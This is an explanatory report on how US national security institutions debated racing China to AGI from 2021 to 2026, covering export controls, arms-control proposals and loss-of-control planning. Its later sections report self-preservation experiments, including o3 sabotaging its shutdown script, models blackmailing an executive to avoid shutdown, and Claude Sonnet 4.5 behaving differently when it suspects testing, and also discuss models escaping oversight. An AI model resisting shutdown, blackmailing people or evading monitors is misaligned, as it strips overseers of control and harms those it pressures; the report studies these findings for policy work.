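# United States national security community positions on racing to AGI, 2023–2026

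## Who speaks for US national security on AI, and what they believed before 2023

Since 2023, people who work on US national security have disagreed about whether the United States should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some think the gravest danger is that China will build it first. Others think a race would make the country less safe by provoking an attack, producing systems nobody controls, or both. Participants in the debate include current and former officials, commissions that Congress set up, and the research institutes that advise them. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from the study of nuclear weapons. Many participants started from a position formed in 2021 and 2022, when people in Washington worried about technological competition with China in general and AGI was a side issue.

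### Terms

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human performance on a wide range of cognitive tasks. A single system that could review a contract, repair faulty software and plan a supply convoy about as well as professionals in those jobs would count. Definitions differ in their details. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues each used their own definition, and their editors observed that most of these also required some autonomy, meaning that the system can carry out a task without a person directing every step. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system would far outperform the best human codebreakers and chemists at their own work.

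Racing means speeding up AI development to reach AGI before a rival, and accepting added risk to do so. A government that waives two months of safety tests because it believes a Chinese laboratory is close to AGI would be racing, while one that builds more power plants for data centers may only be competing. People call both "racing", which confuses much of the dispute.

The usual reason for racing is first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in power for the first state to build AGI. For example, that state could use its system to break into every rival's military networks and secure its own, and no rival might ever catch up. Making that gain last is the hardest part. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for just four years, from 1945 to 1949.

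A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make a rival less safe, and the rival responds in a way that leaves both worse off. In the textbook case, missile defense, a state builds interceptors to protect its cities. Its neighbor concludes that its own missiles no longer deter anyone and builds more of them. Both states have then spent heavily and are in greater danger than before.

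A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack responds to a threat the attacker thinks is imminent. Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since any Iraqi bomb was years off. Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the standard example of preemption, because Egyptian troops had massed on the border, though historians still argue about how imminent the threat was. Sabotaging a data center because it might produce AGI in three years would be preventive.

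### Whose words bind anyone

Only government can make binding rules. Congress passes statutes, the president issues executive orders that bind federal agencies, and the Commerce Department issues rules that bind companies, sometimes foreign ones, under threat of fines and prison. Speeches by serving officials are not binding, but exporters and foreign governments read them closely because a rule often follows.

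Former officials have experience, contacts and press attention, but no formal power. Jake Sullivan, for example, was President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025. When he later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* about the technological rivalry with China, he was a professor at Harvard, and no agency had to act on his views.

Congressional commissions advise the government but do not set its policy. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, Congress and the executive branch nominated the commission's 15 members, and its task was to make recommendations to both. It also drafted bills and executive orders for them. Its recommendations had no force until Congress or the executive branch adopted them, as Congress did with several early ones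 in the defense act for fiscal year 2021. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a standing body that reports to Congress every year, is also advisory.

RAND, a nonprofit research organization in California, has large government contracts and runs research centers for the Air Force, the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, so people read its papers as Pentagon thinking. But its publications carry a notice that they do not necessarily reflect the opinions of clients or sponsors, and much of the money for its AGI work comes from elsewhere. RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative is funded by RAND's operating income and by gifts from philanthropic supporters, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Several of these donors have long given money to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.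 RAND's publications also take different positions on AGI. The initiative and Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania, jointly commissioned a collection by Kreps and colleagues. In it, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster, more transparent race might make the world more stable, while Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues that unbridled competition invites disaster. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, another RAND publication, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) set out to turn what they call "polarized debates" into concrete strategies.

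Independent institutes such as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have no binding authority either. They influence policy by supplying aims and arguments that officials can adopt. For example, a CNAS report on chips proposed four objectives for US policy, including secure supply, technological progress at home and "slowing China's technological advances".

These categories fit documents better than people, because people move between institutions. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, had been deputy secretary of defense. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, went on to the White House and in 2022 became president of RAND. Reports from two institutions may therefore owe a lot to the same few people, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks.

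### 2021: a commission tells the country to organize

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report in March 2021. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* centrally argued that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake it in AI within a decade if trends did not change. It said the government was "not organizing or investing to win". The accompanying *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, by Schmidt and vice chair Robert Work, said that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

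The commission recommended creating a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, preparing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI by 2025, and doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It gave chips special attention because a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made most of the world's most advanced ones. Schmidt and Work suggested spending perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing, and the commission wanted the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead of China". A generation is one advance in the manufacturing process, and a new one arrives every two or three years. The commission also asked for export controls (legal limits on selling or sharing technology abroad) on the equipment used to make advanced chips.

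The NSCAI's final report can read like the first call for an AGI race. Schmidt and Work wrote, "We should embrace the AI competition," and the executive summary ended by warning that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". At the same point, a draft circulated in January 2021 had said only that whoever turned AI into applications first would have the advantage. The new wording describes a lead that compounds rather than an ordinary commercial or military lead, which is much closer to the premise of the later argument for racing.

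But the commission meant a competition over AI as it then existed, spread through weapons, intelligence work and the economy. The NSCAI summary expressly denied that this competition resembled the space race to the moon, which had a finish line. The NSCAI draft gave AGI a paragraph, which said that more general AI would have an enormous impact, including on security, and that the country should keep working towards it, but that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". The published chapter, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, described the AI of the day as having "narrow and deep competencies", fundamentally distinct from what humans can do.

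The commission wanted more testing, arguing that commanders will not use systems that behave unpredictably and Congress will not fund them. It did not ask anyone to accept added risk for the sake of speed. In *Joint Written Testimony* to two House subcommittees, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, but asked the United States to state publicly that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, to seek the same commitment from Russia and China, and to set up forums where competitors could discuss how AI affects stability in a crisis. The final report also opposed a complete break with China, saying that severing research and business ties "could be costly for Americans", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*. The commission wanted to compete hard, but its position did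 not yet amount to racing by the definition given above.

### 2022: "as large of a lead as possible"

Eighteen months later, the White House called for a larger lead than the commission had. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) addressed a September 16 summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank Schmidt had founded to carry on the commission's work. He said export controls had long rested on the premise of keeping "relative" advantages over competitors, a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to "stay only a couple of generations ahead". He argued that this approach no longer fit the strategic environment, and that in technologies on which much else depends, such as advanced chips for computing and memory, the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible."

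Under a sliding scale, the limit on what China may buy can rise whenever American chips improve, so the gap stays about the same size. The commission's "at least two generations" had been a minimum, which officials could have met while selling China better chips each year. Sullivan's formula called for the largest possible lead and set no point at which the lead would be big enough, so the limit has no reason to rise and the gap widens each time American chips improve.

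Sullivan also proposed using export controls more aggressively. He said the restrictions that the United States and its allies had placed on Russia earlier that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that, besides serving as a preventive tool, export controls could harm adversaries and "even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities". A Chinese strategist would have had some reason to see the makings of a security dilemma in that sentence. The speech does not mention AGI. Sullivan listed AI as one of several computing technologies, alongside quantum information systems, and gave equal prominence to biotechnology and clean energy.

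On October 7, 2022, three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the Commerce Department backed it with new export controls on China. Companies now needed a license to sell China the most capable AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips, and Americans needed one to help Chinese plants produce advanced chips. The rules also covered chips that foreign firms made with American technology. Commerce set the limit for AI chips at fixed levels of computing performance and chip-to-chip data speed, roughly those of Nvidia's A100, which had been on sale since 2020. The limit would not rise automatically as newer chips came out, which put Sullivan's doctrine into regulation. Commerce cited China's military modernization and surveillance as its reasons.

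By the end of 2022, the United States had a binding policy of restricting China's access to the hardware that the largest AI models need. It had adopted that policy without deciding, or even publicly asking, whether it wanted to build AGI first. Those who later argued for a race to AGI could present racing as the natural next step.

### Four claims inside "racing is self-defeating"

Opponents of a race to AGI often say the race would be self-defeating. That objection combines four claims, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

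One argument is that racing provokes attack. A rival that fears permanent inferiority may launch a preventive attack, striking or sabotaging the leading country's AI projects while it still can. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that leaders might act because they fear AGI will let a rival destroy their nuclear forces in a first strike, even if no AGI could do so.

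Another concern is that racing produces AI systems nobody controls. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intent in a way they cannot stop or reverse, and it would harm the winner of the race along with everyone else. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group outside the national security community, argues that a competitive race leaves no opportunity to solve the technical problems of control. It calls the contest with China a "hopium war" driven by the delusion that AGI can be controlled.

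The claim that racing leads developers to skimp on safety and security is about how developers behave. Brundage, writing in the same collection as Mueller, says that rivalry gives companies and countries a reason to cut corners, and that this is already visible in the commercial sector. He says the consequences grow with the power of the systems, from flawed consumer products to catastrophic security failures. This can happen without any AI turning against its operators, since a perfectly obedient model with poor safeguards could still help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

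The final claim is that a rival can steal the gains. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without the cost of training it. If a state raced to AGI with weak security and its rival copied the weights, it would have paid for the rival's AGI too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a motivated state from stealing model weights.

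## 2023: Kissinger and Allison propose arms control for AI

In *Foreign Affairs* on October 13, 2023, a year after the October 2022 chip controls, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison proposed another way of dealing with China over AI. They called for arms control, meaning agreed limits between rivals on the building, testing or use of a weapon or technology. Kissinger had been secretary of state and national security adviser under Richard Nixon, and had helped negotiate the first limits on American and Soviet missiles. Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, had written the standard study of the Cuban missile crisis. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) wrote that two years of talks with technology leaders had convinced them that AI without constraints could be catastrophic for the United States and the world. They wanted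 governments to start making hard choices at once and correct them later. They did not use the term AGI, and came closest to it when they mentioned machines that "begin to set their own objectives", which some experts expected within five years.

### Lessons from the bomb

In 1946 the United States offered to hand its atomic weapons to a United Nations authority that would be the only body allowed to own any. The Soviet Union refused, and three years later it had its own bomb. Kissinger and Allison thought the boldest AI proposals of 2023 had the same flaw, because they would require leading states to give up some sovereignty. These proposals included Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global controlling body. They wrote that no great power had ever forgone a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. Their own proposal therefore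 assumed that the United States and China would both keep building AI.

Narrower agreements had worked better. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades trying to get ahead of each other, and at the peak held more than 60,000 nuclear weapons between them, but they still agreed to prevent specific outcomes that neither wanted. They banned tests in the atmosphere to protect their own populations from fallout. In 1972 they limited missile defenses to avoid a crisis in which the side that fired first would come out ahead. Because a bomb in the hands of a terrorist or a third country would threaten them both, they exchanged information on keeping warheads secure and brought about the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Meanwhile, deterrence kept them from attacking each other, because each expected to lose more from an attack than it would gain.

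Kissinger and Allison thought that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most advanced models, which gave them a "narrow window" to set rules before others caught up. Each also had selfish reasons to accept some limits. If terrorists used a Chinese model to design a virus, it could kill Americans and Chinese alike, so each government should care how well the other guards its models. R. David Edelman of MIT, a longtime participant in unofficial US–China talks on AI, likewise says in the Brookings Institution podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

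An agreement to keep a technology scarce works only if both countries want it to be scarce, which weakens the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Neither superpower published its bomb designs, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with weights that anyone could download, and some American companies publish weights too.

Kissinger and Allison acknowledged three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that make an agreement on AI harder to reach. First, governments built the bomb, but private companies are building AI, and companies competing for a market will give too little weight to the national interest. Second, each side can count the other's warheads and missiles, but AI is software, and outsiders can barely see who is using it for what. Third, nuclear arms control took decades, but they thought limits on AI had to come before each country built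 the technology into its defenses, which left no time for long negotiations.

### What they asked for

Kissinger and Allison proposed that Biden and Xi talk privately about AI, perhaps right after the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he personally judged the risks, what his government was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. The two leaders would then create an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, modeled on "Track II" diplomacy, in which private experts meet without representing their governments.

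Within the United States, Kissinger and Allison proposed that every company training new models set up a group to study the human and geopolitical effects of its work. They also proposed that the president and Congress create a national commission, modeled on the NSCAI, to propose mandatory safeguards. They suggested continuously assessing the computing capacity needed to train models such as GPT-4, and stress-testing models for extreme risks before release. Formal negotiations would come later and lead to an international framework, with an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

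Kissinger and Allison's proposals were nearly all procedural. They named no type of system to ban, proposed no ceiling on computing power, and specified nothing that either country would have to give up. Talks are hard to object to, but Kissinger and Allison left open whether the two countries could keep to any limit that mattered.

### When arms control works, and how AI scores

Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre, who had worked together at CNAS, had addressed that problem five months earlier in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The paper compared past attempts to restrict weapons, from papal bans on the crossbow to modern missile treaties. Because it was about military uses of AI, its verdicts do not automatically apply to AGI, though its criteria do.

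They argued that states have to want an agreement and be able to keep it. To decide whether they want one, states weigh how useful the weapon is against how horrible or destabilizing they think it is, and usefulness tends to matter more. Most states have renounced poison gas because it is not very useful in battle, while the nuclear powers keep their warheads, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible.

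| Criterion | Lesson from past agreements | How AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | States rarely give up weapons that win wars | Badly: many armed forces expect AI to transform warfare |
| Perceived horror | Cruel, indiscriminate or destabilizing weapons attract bans | Depends on the use; faith in AI's precision weakens the case |
| Clarity | Simple, total bans hold up best in war | Badly for AI in general, better for one specified use |
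| Ability to comply | Rules that are easy to break by accident collapse | No score from Lamberth and Scharre; unpredictable systems would do badly |
| Verification | Each side needs some way to check on the other | Badly: software is hard to observe and quick to change |
| Number of countries | Fewer is better | Badly for AI in general, better for the largest models |

The hardest part of arms control for AI is verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. A weapon's owner could change its software as soon as inspectors left. Lamberth and Scharre suggested regulating things that outsiders can see. For example, states could ban all small armed drones, regardless of their software, or agree on how unmanned ships must behave near other vessels. Such rules would do little to control AI models in data centers.

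Chips are a more promising target for arms control. Training a leading model in 2023 took thousands of specialized chips running for weeks, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together controlled about 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. Governments could therefore restrict who trains the largest models by restricting who gets chips. Some smuggling would not defeat these controls, because a violator would need a great many chips.

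But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. On one image-recognition test, the amount of computing needed for the same performance halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. A finished model also needs far less hardware to run than to train, so controls on chips do little once a copy leaks online, as Meta's LLaMA model did in 2023.

Lamberth and Scharre also wanted Washington to use its hold over chips to constrain Chinese chip production and keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. That is hard to reconcile with the Kissinger–Allison plan. *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), an Australian commentary published in The Strategist the day after the San Francisco-area summit, called it "an unlikely proposition" that Washington could persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while enforcing controls aimed at China itself.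 A supporter of arms control could answer that the chip controls give Washington something to trade, but that only helps if Washington is willing to relax them.

### The case against

In July 2026, the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank long skeptical of arms control, published *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. In it, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argued that an agreement would restrain the United States but not China. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. The paper appeared as number 665 in the institute's Information Series and also in its journal. The journal version added a paragraph on that June's export controls but was otherwise almost unchanged in its argument, so the two versions count as one argument. Dodge and Hochberg say that the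 AI model Claude wrote most of the section on the current state of AI, which contains their case on verification.

They start from the strategist Colin Gray's claim that arms races are about politics. They argue that the United States and China want incompatible world orders and see AI as a means of getting them. Limiting AI would not resolve that conflict, and each state would undermine any limit that significantly reduced its power. The best reply comes from Kissinger and Allison's history, in which Washington and Moscow also wanted incompatible world orders but still signed agreements about dangers they both feared. Lamberth and Scharre likewise found that states mostly comply because they expect others to answer violations with their own, and that it matters little whether an agreement is legally binding. This reply supports agreements about terrorism or accidents well, but it poorly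 supports asking either country to give up the lead in AI, because the political contest is about that lead.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that Beijing has taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to block enforcement of the parts it dislikes. They say American law would hold American companies to an AI treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear treaties. The Los Angeles Times's *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a similar suspicion in Washington, where some believe that China's entry to the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cyber agreement left American companies worse off.

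The trade comparison is limited, because a country that cheats on trade gets richer, while one that lets terrorists get hold of a dangerous model puts itself at risk. Versailles is also an odd comparison, because the victors imposed it on a defeated country. The Soviet record is more useful. It is mixed, and it suggests that the argument about cheating is largely about verification. Moscow signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret weapons program. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which did have inspections, the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed 2,692 missiles.

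Dodge and Hochberg think verification is close to impossible because one model can do legal work, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins in a single day, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. But they also want strict export controls on chips, cloud computing and software. A government that could track chips well enough to deny them to China would have some of the tools needed to count them under a treaty. They admit that tracking is poor today. In February 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips.

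Unlike export controls, a treaty would also require access to data centers inside China, including those that run on Chinese chips. Even Jake Sullivan, who wants more diplomacy, concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that verification is harder for AI because algorithms lack the detectable signatures of missiles. Dodge and Hochberg have the stronger argument on this point for most uses of AI, but it is less clearly right for the largest training runs, which need many chips in one or a few places.

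They also question China's motives, since China is behind in advanced models and chips and would gain if an agreement slowed everyone else down. The historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, draws the opposite conclusion from China's lag. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) revived Kissinger's proposal, arguing that China needs limits now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to American attack, whereas the Soviets refused to discuss limits until they had caught up. His argument gives China a good reason to sign an agreement, but a weaker one to keep it after catching up.

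Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should deny China the technology and move "as quickly as possible". Yet they cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. They take this as evidence that AI systems are starting to protect themselves, but do not explain how moving faster would keep such systems under control. In March 2025, Eric Schmidt and co-authors proposed another alternative to a treaty, deterrence by sabotage.

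### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on November 15, 2023, almost exactly when Kissinger and Allison had suggested. Kissinger died two weeks later. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) had one sentence on AI, which said the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced systems through government talks. Fentanyl, military communications and Taiwan all got more space. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the AI result "a modest deliverable". Kissinger and Allison got the leaders' meeting they had requested, but there is no public sign of the extended discussion of AI they had wanted, or of a joint advisory group. Private experts were already talking without such a group, in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University had run since about 2019.

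The promised government talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. US officials had stressed beforehand that American policies were not up for negotiation, according to TechCentral (2024). The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) said the United States had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, but did not report any agreement.

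Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at the Brookings Institution, called the effort "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda. Sullivan instead told the newspaper that the Chinese were "not as AGI-pilled" as the Americans and tended to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Better preparation might have fixed the agenda, but it could not have made Beijing fear loss of control. The Chinese attitude in Geneva also fits poorly with Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China strongly prefers AI arms control, at least as of 2024. The meeting was the government conversation Kissinger and Allison had asked for, but it did not begin negotiations on an international framework.

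The one concrete result was an agreement between Biden and Xi in Lima on November 16, 2024, that any decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control, recorded in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Sullivan says the statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and China did not want to expose a difference with Moscow. He argues that it proved the two countries could manage risks while competing.

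The statement does well on most of Lamberth and Scharre's criteria. It is simple, it needed only two countries, and neither gives up much by keeping a person in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it has no means of verification, and Lamberth and Scharre had warned that an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command and control. It is also narrower than some descriptions suggest. It covers only the decision itself, not AI in early warning or targeting, which could shape what the person deciding believes. In 2021, the NSCAI had recommended seeking this commitment from China and Russia. The statement is a small arms control measure that covers one use of AI and does not limit either country's development of more powerful systems.

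Most of Kissinger and Allison's other proposals were not adopted. Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, came close to the safeguards they had suggested by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report large training runs and safety test results to the government, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Congress did not create the national commission. Governments did not set up an agency like the IAEA, and Edelman was still hearing calls for such an agency at a UN conference in the summer of 2026.

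Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it." According to AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue*, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years after Geneva, until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue.

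## From 2024: loss of control is studied as a national security threat

At the Geneva talks in May 2024, Chinese officials treated loss of control over AI as almost theoretical. Many people in Washington would have agreed, and it was still mainly AI researchers who worried about it. By 2026, security analysts had written definitions, warning scales and emergency plans for it. Their work also gave opponents of a race to AGI an argument that does not depend on how China reacts.

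### The State Department orders a study

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run the four-person company Gladstone AI, began briefing federal officials on AI risks in 2021. Officials often agreed that the risks were serious but said another office should handle them, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The brothers eventually found interest at the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a study that could help it decide whether to add AI to that list, and Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

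*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall 2024) drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, safety organizations and the leading AI laboratories. Mark Beall had worked at the Defense Department. *Defense in Depth* defined AGI more strictly than most, as a system that outperforms humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain. It defined loss of control as such a system becoming so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

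In this account, the danger starts with training methods that do not reliably give a system the goals its makers intended. A capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist being turned off, since it cannot finish its task once off. Competition makes this worse, because the first company to reach AGI expects to earn most of the profits, and safeguards bring in no revenue.

Gladstone's evidence was mostly testimony. Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, reported that some laboratory staff privately put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4 and 20 percent, and that Gladstone warned these guesses were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened that year, which was the likely outcome even if the guesses were right. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, shared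 Gladstone's fears but thought the report would not persuade an informed skeptic. Gladstone described the worries of three laboratory insiders but gave no figures for how many of the other 200 or so people it spoke to felt the same way. It conceded that it had only theoretical arguments about the size of the loss-of-control risk.

Gladstone proposed immediate temporary safeguards and tighter chip controls, followed by a federal regulator with licensing powers and later an international agency. Its most contested idea was a legal limit on the computing power used to train models. A company would need permission to train a model above one level, and training above a higher level would be illegal. The regulator could raise the ceiling as evidence of safety came in, or lower it if existing models proved dangerous. To set the levels, Harris and colleagues adapted the idea of breakout time from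 nuclear nonproliferation, defining it as the time an actor starting from scratch would need to train a model as good as the best in existence. Their worked example aimed for a breakout time of 18 months for a GPT-4 equivalent.

Mowshowitz read that example as setting the ceiling at 10²⁵ computing operations. An outside estimate put GPT-4's training at about twice that, so the rule would have made it illegal to train a model that had already been on sale for a year. A reply under the commentary, apparently from Gladstone, said that all the numbers were illustrations and that the regulator would choose its own.

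The report's first page carried a notice that its views were not the government's, and a State Department official repeated this to CNN while confirming that the department had commissioned the work. The department did not answer TIME's questions, including one about whether the bureau had added AI to its list. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban without an outside shock. Federal policy used computing thresholds to trigger reporting, and nobody in power was proposing to use them to stop a training run.

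### CNAS puts it further down the list

Three months later, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers gave loss of control much less prominence in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). They thought public debate about AI had split between present harms, such as biased algorithms, and human extinction, and that security officials were missing the risks in between. They classified crises by how well states can cope with them. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable or mismanaged. An existential event overwhelms every state's ability to respond and ends in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization. Gladstone's worst case is existential by this test, while an AI-assisted biological attack or a financial meltdown triggered by trading software is catastrophic.

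Drexel and Withers told officials to focus on catastrophes, which they considered less speculative and closer at hand. They listed loss of control as one of six technical faults, alongside problems like poor calibration (a system being more confident than it should be). They expected disasters to come from several faults at once, such as an unreliable model in a nuclear command system whose operators trust it too much. Their evidence came from past accidents in finance, cybersecurity, weapons programs and nuclear command, and they judged that the AI of 2024 did not yet change the risk much in any one field.

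The paper's recommendations were correspondingly mild. It called for better testing, studies of AI in high-risk fields, international norms and plans for AI disasters that start abroad. It also warned against fixating on worst cases "at the expense of pioneering a strategically indispensable, powerful new technology". All of its recommendations were compatible with the United States going as fast as it can.

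### Planning for an escape

Loss of control was easier for emergency planners to take up because they can prepare for a disaster without first settling how likely it is. In July, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) included it among three scenarios for federal preparedness. A year later, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defined it as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This definition is broader than Gladstone's because it includes cases where people might regain control of the system.

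As evidence, Somani and colleagues pointed to early signs of deception, self-preservation and self-replication in advanced models. In their route to harm, such a model evades human oversight, and because essential services increasingly rely on AI, its failure could disrupt many of them at once. They found gaps at every stage of a response:

- **Detection.** Developers mostly test their own models, few outsiders check the results, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Governments and companies have not agreed on which abilities or warning signs matter.
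- **Escalation.** Company safety policies differ, and none of them fixes the point at which an incident becomes an emergency.
- **Containment.** Firewalls and malware scanners may not be enough, and containment may fail altogether if the system has already gained control of significant resources.

They recommended a shared definition, tracking of computing resources, mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, regular drills, faster containment tools and better security for model weights. RAND also ran its own drill. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played the president's top security advisers and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

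In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, tried to fill the escalation gap. Its paper *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows the intelligence agencies' practice of "indications and warning", in which analysts agree beforehand on the signs that should raise an alarm. On the paper's five-level scale, isolated incidents in working systems are level 2, a consistent pattern across different uses is level 3, and measurable harm or evidence of deliberate concealment is level 4. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

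By then lawmakers were also using the term. California's Senate Bill 53 and a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal both refer to loss of control, though Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) said that policymakers still had no shared understanding of what it meant. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergencies with federal officials, says that no federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Little of the planning for loss of control bears directly on whether to race. A government can practice its response to an AI system's escape whether it is speeding up AI development or slowing it down, which probably explains why few people openly oppose such planning.

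### 2026: experiments, and an old federation of atomic scientists

The Federation of American Scientists, founded by Manhattan Project veterans in 1945, gathered about 80 officials, researchers and people from industry at the Capitol in September 2025. Its account, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), describes loss of control as systems pursuing the wrong objectives in ways that people find hard to detect or interrupt. Participants traced the danger to the same qualities that make advanced AI worth buying. A system that works for weeks with little supervision can also go wrong for that long, and one trained to succeed in a competitive market may deceive people or avoid shutdown if that helps it succeed.

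The report's evidence is the judgment of the meeting's participants, who spoke on condition that nobody would be named. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, co-hosted the meeting and paid for the report, but the six policy options are moderate: definitions based on capabilities, government testing, war games that include loss of control, information sharing with companies, closer work with allies, and a coordination center modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center. Participants doubted that a government-run Manhattan Project for AI was feasible and thought it might backfire.

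CNAS returned to the subject in March 2026 with much better evidence. Withers, who had helped list loss of control as one of six technical faults in 2024, wrote a whole paper with two colleagues on misalignment, meaning that a system pursues something other than what its operators intended. *Off Target* (2026) explains why this is worse than ordinary unreliability. If a targeting system is merely bad at recognizing tanks, a more capable version will hit more tanks, but if it has learned the wrong targets, it will hit more of those instead.

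They could cite experiments, most of them run by the developers. In June 2025, Anthropic researchers put leading models in a simulated company, where the models could read email and learned that they were about to be shut down. The models regularly chose to blackmail the executive responsible. Withers and colleagues accept that the scenario was contrived and that deployed models have behaved much better. But tests may also understate the problem. On some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting that it was being tested more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed that suspicion.

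They worried most about two kinds of failure because people might be unable to undo them. A model with strong hacking skills could copy itself outside its operators' reach, and a misaligned model that helps build its successors could pass its faults on to them. They recommended buying from at least two independent developers, running exercises that assume the model is working against its operators, and spending federal money on alignment research that companies have little reason to fund.

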